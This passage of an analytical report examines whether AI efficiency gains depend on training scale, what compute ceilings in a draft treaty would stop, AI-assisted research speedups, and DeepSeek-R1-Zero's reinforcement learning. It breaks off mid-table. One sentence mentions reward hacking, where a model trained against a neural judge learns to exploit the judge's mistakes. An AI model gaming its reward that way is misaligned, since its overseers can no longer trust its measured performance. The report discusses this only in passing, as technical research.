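Epoch AI observes that models kept improving in the year before February 2026, although training compute grew little. That year is the closest thing to a real test of progress under a fixed compute limit, but the leading developers used far more than 10^25 FLOP per training run and also let their models reason for longer.

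## From LSTM to Transformer: whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Most yearly estimates of software progress assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried the best-known inventions of those years in small training runs and added published estimates for others, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

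They concluded that most of the missing gain came from a few inventions that save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. If they are right, a ceiling on training compute would also slow progress from better methods.

### A gain that changes with compute

Researchers usually give a compute-equivalent gain as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues instead define it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach some loss, the new method needs C/f(C).

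A method is scale-independent if f is the same at every scale, so that a method that halves the compute needed at 10^18 FLOP also halves it at 10^24 FLOP. It is scale-dependent if f changes with C. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the difference with a graph of ability against compute, where a scale-independent invention moves the whole line sideways and a scale-dependent one changes its slope.

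### What single changes contribute

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that undo one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped parts for older or simpler versions, and compared the compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
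| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

The changes also achieve less together than their separate gains suggest. Undoing four of them at once gives a model much like the original Transformer of 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as that model, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

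The researchers then extended the comparison back to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading language model design before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can use every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

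Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. Forecasts that multiply the published gains of separate inventions are probably too high for the same reason.

### A gap that widens with compute

Next, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9 and fitted a formula to the best results for each design:

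Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

The exponent for the 2017-style Transformer was 0.089, which is close enough to the modern Transformer's that the researchers treat the changes since 2017 as scale-independent. Even so small a difference would roughly double the efficiency gain between 10^16 and 10^24 FLOP if it held across that whole range.

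Lines with different slopes can make one old invention look like years of steady progress. Suppose a company adopts the Transformer in 2017, never improves its methods again, and uses ten times as much compute every two years. The two formulas then give:

| Year | Company's compute (FLOP) | Loss | Compute an LSTM would need | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10^18 | 3.73 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91 |
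| 2019 | 10^19 | 3.37 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 |
| 2021 | 10^20 | 3.09 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540 |
| 2023 | 10^21 | 2.86 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| 2025 | 10^22 | 2.68 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3,200 |

A researcher comparing the company's models with LSTMs would see efficiency rise by 56 per cent a year, even though the company had discovered nothing since 2017. If the company had kept using 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have stayed at 91.

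Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a projected series of mixture-of-experts models whose compute grows at the historical rate. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise when measured against ordinary modern Transformers.

### Correcting the balance between parameters and data

The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on parameters, with parameter count growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study corrected this and led to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

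Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed that DeepMind's loss formula was right and worked out how much compute the older advice would waste. At 10^19 FLOP, the two approaches are about equally good. By their calculation, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 7 at 10^23 FLOP, 18 at 10^24 and 46 at 10^25.

In the latest version of the paper, all the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. These two changes give a gain of about 1,270-fold, and everything else gives 2.7-fold. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small inventions could explain the difference.

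Higher figures from earlier versions still circulate. The 2026 conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives 6,930-fold for the same period, and others quote 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025. All these totals are sensitive to the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. Changing that gap by 25 per cent in either direction moves the latest total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold.

### Inventions that need compute and inventions that don't

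In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known inventions into two groups. Compute-dependent inventions help mainly in large training runs and may hurt small ones, while compute-independent inventions help at every scale. The researchers estimated each invention's gain from published results, then tested five of the inventions on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the invention wasted compute.

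| Method | Group | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory in use) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
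| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (runs faster on the same chips) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The published gains support the idea that the biggest inventions need compute. Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that these inventions account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total effect.

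The researchers' own experiments are less clear. Neither of the compute-dependent methods they tested beat the baseline at either model size, though both trailed it by less at the larger size. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that pattern is real, some improvements help more in small training runs and would keep their value under a compute limit.

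The figures behind the Transformer's entry are a small independent check on Gundlach and colleagues' findings. In the original 2017 translation experiments, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older model that took 23 times as much compute. A larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly matched a group of older models that took 52 times as much. The efficiency gain therefore rose 2.2-fold while compute rose sevenfold, close to the 2.1-fold rise predicted by the fitted formulas for LSTMs and Transformers. But these are only two comparisons, and they differ in kind because the first is with a single model and the second is with a group.

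### Mixture-of-experts models gain more at larger scales

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs double efficiency at every scale, which is probably an underestimate. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula in which the advantage over ordinary models grows with compute. The formula predicts a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts for each token, a ratio similar to Kimi K2's.

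Forethought, a research group, cites another study that puts the gain at 20-fold with only 10^20 FLOP. In both studies the gain grows with scale, but their estimates of its size differ widely. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies cases in which adding experts mainly shifts the line without changing its slope.

An efficiency gain that grows with scale helps a developer under a compute ceiling if the gain is already large below that ceiling. A 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP would be available under all three ceilings, and it would be larger at 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling would rule out only the further growth above it.

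### The argument that a ceiling slows software progress

These findings support a simple argument in favour of compute ceilings:

1. Most past gains in training efficiency came from methods whose advantage grew with compute.
2. A ceiling stops the compute used in each run from growing.
3. Efficiency gains under a ceiling would therefore be slower than past gains.

Forethought estimated the slowdown using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With compute growing as it did between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, so the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, and the compute needed would have halved about every 13 months.

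At the slower rate of efficiency gains, a compute ceiling would hold models back for longer. A run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 after 26 months, instead of the 15 months implied by the draft treaty's threefold yearly gain.

Even a halving time of 13 months overstates the progress from continuing research. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, which gives about a 91-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. The other inventions contributed about 1.7-fold in eight years. At that rate, the compute needed would halve only about once a decade.

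That figure is too pessimistic a forecast for assistants, because models trained with a fixed amount of compute have improved much faster.

### How far the experiments reach

The largest runs by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 FLOP, and their LSTM runs all used less than 10^17. A run at the middle ceiling would use a million times as much compute as their largest. Epoch AI objects that the slope of the lines may change over so large an increase.

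The formulas fit the small runs very well, so the main risk is that the researchers did not get the best out of every design. Turning off a setting called dropout cut the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A similar discovery at larger scale could narrow the gap with Transformers, since developers have spent years tuning Transformers but not large LSTMs.

Earlier studies give mixed support to the idea that efficiency gains depend on scale. One found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech, while another found little difference between Transformers and LSTM-Transformer hybrids.

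A better test would measure how much models improve at several fixed compute budgets. Ho and colleagues, who combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, assume in their main estimate that better methods add the same amount of capability at every budget. If better methods instead make extra compute more valuable, they write, models would improve more each year at larger fixed budgets, so those held at 10^25 FLOP would improve faster than those held at 10^23. They left the test for future work.

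Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed, but by small they mean runs far below any of the ceilings here. They place the 2025 compute frontier at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is twice the lowest ceiling and a fifth of the middle one, because they use the trend for notable models rather than the largest ones.

### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and they left out reinforcement learning and other post-training. Training data and post-training are probably the two main sources of recent improvement. They cite a study that found a tenfold gain from one carefully filtered dataset, although most web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

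*Pretraining progress is mostly data* is a useful comparison because it starts in 2019, after the move to Transformers. At 10^19 FLOP or less, newer recipes alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.24 a year. Newer recipes and datasets together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or by half about every 18 months. That is well below the usual threefold estimate, which supports the claim that progress is slower at a small fixed scale. But it is still far faster than halving once a decade, even though the experiment left out synthetic data and post-training.

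The experiment also suggests why new model designs contribute so little in small runs. Many of them keep very large runs stable, for example by stopping the numbers inside the model from growing out of control, and are hardly needed at 10^19 FLOP.

Distillation adds another gain that these studies miss, at least until developers under a ceiling have learned what they can from the existing teachers.

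There is little evidence on how the benefits of reinforcement learning change with scale, though Forethought thinks they probably grow. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. But no one has published a curve showing how the gain changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Such a curve would be hard to produce because reinforcement learning comes last, so its results depend on every earlier stage of training.

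Reinforcement learning already works in models trained with far less compute than the highest ceiling allows, such as QwQ-32B, however its benefit changes with scale. A ceiling would block only any further benefit that appears in larger models.

### What a ceiling would stop

Developers under a ceiling would keep every efficiency gain they already have. If the fitted lines hold, a Transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with about 19,000 times as much compute. A developer under the middle ceiling would keep this entire advantage and the gain from dividing compute correctly between parameters and data.

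The ceiling would stop the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs from growing further. But nobody trains large LSTMs any more, so this growth only reflects how a Transformer improves with more compute. Adding the lost growth in the Transformer's advantage to the lost growth in compute would count part of the same loss twice.

If past estimates credited new inventions with gains that came from larger training runs, forecasts under fixed compute should start from a lower rate of efficiency improvement. This applies most to model design and least to data and post-training, where the evidence that gains depend on scale is weaker.

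### A new method could still change the slope

The argument also assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones. Yet the Transformer succeeded in training runs of 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, at least 4,000 times less compute than the lowest ceiling allows. Another invention of that kind could still succeed under a ceiling.

Suppose a new design matches the Transformer at 10^18 FLOP, and its advantage then grows with scale as fast as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. It would cut the compute needed about 90-fold at 10^23 FLOP, 210-fold at 10^24 and 520-fold at 10^25. This is only an illustration, and such inventions are rare. Researchers might also need very large experiments to recognise one.

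Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a simple model of the opposite case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until their quality equals the compute.

But they also suggest that cause and effect could run the other way. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, past experience understates what they could achieve under a lasting limit on compute.

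### Whether bans on research would matter less

The draft treaty restricts research on algorithms because better methods would steadily make its compute ceiling less effective at limiting capabilities. Forethought concludes that if much of the past gain from better methods depended on training runs growing, a ceiling would stay effective for longer without restrictions on research, and the case for those restrictions would be weaker.

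Conversely, if governments let compute grow and tried to restrict only research, scale-dependent inventions would become easier to discover. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

Sanderson and colleagues reach a different conclusion from similar evidence. They expect limits on hardware to slow the largest breakthroughs, but they expect progress to continue because some inventions help at every scale. They therefore want governments to monitor and perhaps guide research on algorithms as well.

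How long a ceiling has to last affects which conclusion is more persuasive. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 7 months, it falls tenfold in just under two years. If it halves every 13 months, the same drop takes about three and a half years. The slower rate would make a research ban much less important for a pause of a year or two, but for a treaty meant to last decades, it would only postpone the problem.

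A research ban is also partly meant to guard against rare inventions, and an average rate of progress is a poor guide to those. The Transformer shows that one design can account for most of a decade's gains. Forethought accepts that scale dependence makes past rates less reliable for predicting future progress, which could be faster or slower than they suggest. Its case for relaxing research bans is strongest for work on model design, and much weaker for synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, which the draft treaty also covers.

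## Thirty-six training innovations and the compute needed to find them

A ceiling on training runs could also make better methods harder to find, because researchers usually test an idea by training models with it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute used to train the models in that paper. Where a paper described its chips, Barnett also added up the chips' speeds.

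| Innovation | Year | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | Under 0.1 |
| ZeRO (splits the memory needed for training across chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the thirty-six innovations took almost no compute to find. Most of these do the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers can check them with a few training steps, though sometimes only on a large cluster.

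About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute to find than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The caps in this analysis limit the total compute for all of a project's experiments, so they are stricter than a cap on each run. Even so, 24 of the 36 innovations each took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and the draft treaty requires no approval for runs of that size. Twenty-nine took less than 10^23 FLOP, and all 36 took less than 10^24.

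However, the compute needed to find each innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about twofold, excluding the nine innovations that took the least compute. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The exception was DeepSeek's method for balancing the load between experts, which took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the trend continued, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028.

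Cheaper chips don't explain this growth, since computing power per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year. But researchers may have used more compute because their employers had more of it, not because the ideas required it. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

The hardware result is weaker than the compute result. Barnett could estimate the hardware for only 23 innovations, none of which dates from 2024. A hardware limit also mainly delays work. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 10^23 FLOP in a year.

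### What a count of innovations leaves out

Counting innovations treats them all as equally useful. Thirteen of the 36 only make the same calculations run faster or spread them over more chips, which doesn't help a developer who has run out of permitted operations. Leaving those out changes little, since 12 of the other 23 took less than 10^22 FLOP to find.

Two innovations, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for most of the measured efficiency gain, but they took very different amounts of compute to find. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla study used about 2,600 times as much compute, although DeepMind spread it over several hundred runs that would each have been legal under the lowest ceiling.

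DeepMind then trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens to confirm the rule. That run took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, several times Barnett's total for the study, so that total must exclude it. Barnett warns more generally that the first paper on a method often contains only small experiments, and that proving the method works in large models can take far more compute.

The catalogue also leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and anything that closed companies learned from their own large runs. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since some of what they used was surely wasted.

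Post-training is missing too, and it may have been harder to discover with small models. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. It also quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

That is a serious problem for a company about to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, because it can't run many tests at that size. A developer under a compute ceiling has an easier task, because it needs only methods that work at the ceiling and can test them there. However, it could no longer copy new methods from much larger runs.

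### Speed contests with a small GPT-2

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this took 45 minutes in early 2024, 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students, after dozens of failed experiments, cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds in May 2026.

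The total gain is 33-fold in about two years, with runs that each take only about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. Most of it came in the first year, when contestants could add techniques that researchers had already published, such as rotary position encoding. From January 2025 to May 2026, training time fell by a factor of 2.2, or about 1.8-fold a year.

Nearly all of the saving seems to have come from doing fewer operations, which is the kind that counts under a compute limit. The largest share came from changes to the model's design. Better data contributed nothing, because the rules don't allow changes to the training text.

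Much of the gain carried over to a second contest with models of about 350 million parameters, though it was slightly smaller there. Some tricks suit only one size of model, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, doesn't expect all of them to work in larger ones. At least one, Muon, has been used in a much larger model. Muon is an optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters after each step. It came out of the speedrun in 2024, and Moonshot used a modified version to train Kimi K2 with about ten million times as much compute as a record run. Moonshot first had to add a safeguard because some values inside the model grew too large.

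So people can find useful methods with less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the lowest ceiling allows. But the contest measures only how well a model predicts web text, so it can't show whether the same methods make a better assistant.

### Letting AI do the searching

If people could still use models trained before the ceiling, they could use them to look for better methods. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a small test of this. For two weeks the company let coding agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The aim is to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible.

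The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. They used 14,000 chip-hours, or roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a fifth of what the lowest ceiling allows for one run. The average experiment used about 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods that people had posted. When Prime Intellect required new ideas, the agents produced many, but none improved on the baseline. They sometimes abandoned a promising method without tuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect calls the experiment a lower bound on what such agents could do, and newer models have since replaced both of the models it used. According to a researcher's post listed on Backlist (2026), AI-assisted work by the company Recursive cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds in June 2026.

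The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

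These estimates are uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The index also covers mostly well-defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

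If the central estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so doubling the overall pace through better methods alone requires finding them perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, the labour speed-up must be roughly the square of that figure. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

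### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Those experiments run on chips that companies also want for training and for serving customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit for this reason. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

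Ten times as much labour speeds up progress about 3.5-fold if research compute stays fixed, and tenfold if compute also increases tenfold. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic increased research compute in step with labour, compute accounts for 45 per cent of the acceleration, and AI's share falls from 80 to 44 per cent.

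This assumes that Anthropic did so and that the additional chips didn't cost sharply more. METR found that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but research compute is a separate quantity, so the possibility remains open. METR also found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but that finding may also depend on Anthropic's ability to buy more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, or how easily labour can replace compute. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024, as computing got cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more compute. If it is above one, enough additional labour can make up for a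 shortage of compute.

Their first model gave 2.58, meaning that labour easily replaces compute. Their second gave about zero. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it measures research compute relative to the compute of a full training run. Although computing got cheaper, training runs grew so quickly that each full-sized experiment became more expensive.

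The data aren't enough to determine which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second result badly wrong.

### What each view implies for models under a ceiling

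Suppose first that AI labour can largely replace experiments, and that old models let developers find better methods 2.5 times as fast. If the compute needed for a given ability would otherwise fall threefold a year, it would instead fall about 16-fold a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then match today's runs of 10^27 FLOP after two and a half years instead of more than six.

This progress wouldn't speed itself up at first, because the automated researchers would stay at the level of the old models until models trained under the ceiling overtook them. Companies could run more copies of the researchers in the meantime, but each new method would be harder to find than the last.

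If experiments are the bottleneck, old models would add much less, and the threefold rate would be a better guide. But a ceiling on each run would also ease this bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, progress depends on how many full-sized experiments a company can run, and a ceiling stops the full size from growing. The compute for one run of 10^27 FLOP is enough for 1,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, so a company that kept its chips could test far more ideas at full size than it can now.

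On that view, a law would slow discovery only if it also limited the total compute used for research. Tadepalli draws a similar conclusion about regulation. The draft treaty's restrictions on research partly do this.

If AI labour matters most, the law would instead have to control what people do with finished models. Barnett's *The Closing Window* proposes letting people keep running existing models only if they aren't dangerous, and it counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful one. Governments would then have to monitor the use of dangerous models, even on small clusters. METR's findings suggest that the best models of late 2026 may already be close to meeting that definition of dangerous.

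## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and self-play: improving without a stronger teacher

Distillation would stop improving models under a ceiling once they had learned what they could from the last large teachers. Developers would then need another way to tell better answers from worse ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards provides one for maths and programming, where a program can check the model's own attempts. One of the best-documented cases is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had only been pretrained, and gave it no examples of reasoning to copy.

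### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a loop that ran 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning before each final answer.
2. A program gives each answer a reward. For maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming it runs the code on test cases. Answers in the required format earn a second reward.
3. The program works out how far each answer's reward lies above or below the average of the 16 for that question.
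4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, token by token.

The third step produces a number called the group-relative advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ignoring the format reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

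| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets the strongest push. A question that the model always or never gets right teaches it nothing.

The program checks only the final answer, not the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a judge here, because a model that trains against one for long enough learns to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

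### What R1-Zero gained

On the 2024 AIME contest, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant made from the same base model with the usual post-training, scored 39.2, about 39 points below R1-Zero's 77.9.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, although nobody had shown the model how to use the extra length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

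R1-Zero was still a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on examples of readable reasoning and answers to general questions, along with more reinforcement learning. These stages also improved reasoning. R1 solved 34 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 17 per cent for R1-Zero.

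### The compute it took

R1-Zero's training used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). That is about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of what V3's pretraining took, and comes to a cost of about $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that the chips achieved 23 per cent of their 8-bit peak speed in V3's pretraining, which is about 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second. If they did as well in reinforcement learning, R1-Zero took:

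101,000 × 3,600 × (3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is slightly above the draft treaty's post-training cap of 10^23. But chips usually run less efficiently in reinforcement learning, because they spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time. Counting tokens gives a lower figure. The model generated about 5.3 million answers, and each token takes roughly eight operations per active parameter to generate and learn from. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the total was about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the cap.

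Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an older, much higher estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's published GPU hours imply less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero and R1 together, even if the GPUs ran as fast as in pretraining.

This run would therefore probably have fit under the post-training cap, but a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out the model it started from, V3, whose pretraining used more than three times that much.

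### Traces of other models in the base

R1-Zero had no teacher in post-training, but its base model may have learned from other models in pretraining. DeepSeek trained that base, V3, on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek accepts that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. That addresses the charge of deliberate copying, but it does not show how much the web pages contributed.

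DeepSeek also ran a cleaner test, on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data can't have included text from such models. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's own assistant version, and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6. Text from older chatbots could still have helped, but the method evidently doesn't depend on copying a reasoning model.

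### The same method on a smaller model

A teacher is still very useful where one exists. DeepSeek gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared the result with the version of the same base model that it had distilled from R1:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
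| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter model gained less from reinforcement learning than from distillation from R1, whose base model has 20 times as many parameters. Developers under a compute ceiling could run reinforcement learning on the largest model they can legally train, then distill the result into smaller ones.

In DeepSeek's early attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model gave longer, more repetitive answers but were no more accurate on AIME. The company concluded that the method needs a sufficiently large base model. The Qwen2-Math result complicates this conclusion, because that model also has 7 billion parameters. It was built for mathematics, so what a model learns in pretraining probably matters as well as its size.

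### Models that write their own problems

R1-Zero still needed people to collect questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement by having one model both write and solve problems, with a Python interpreter checking its work.

Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The interpreter runs the program to find the output, then the model has to supply one missing part. It may have to predict the 12, find an input that produces 12 ([6] is also right), or write the program from several input-output examples.

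The model also earns a reward for each problem it poses. If it solves the problem in a quarter of its attempts, the reward is 0.75. If it always or never solves the problem, the reward is zero. This pushes the model towards posing problems that it can solve only some of the time.

The table gives average scores on three programming and six mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
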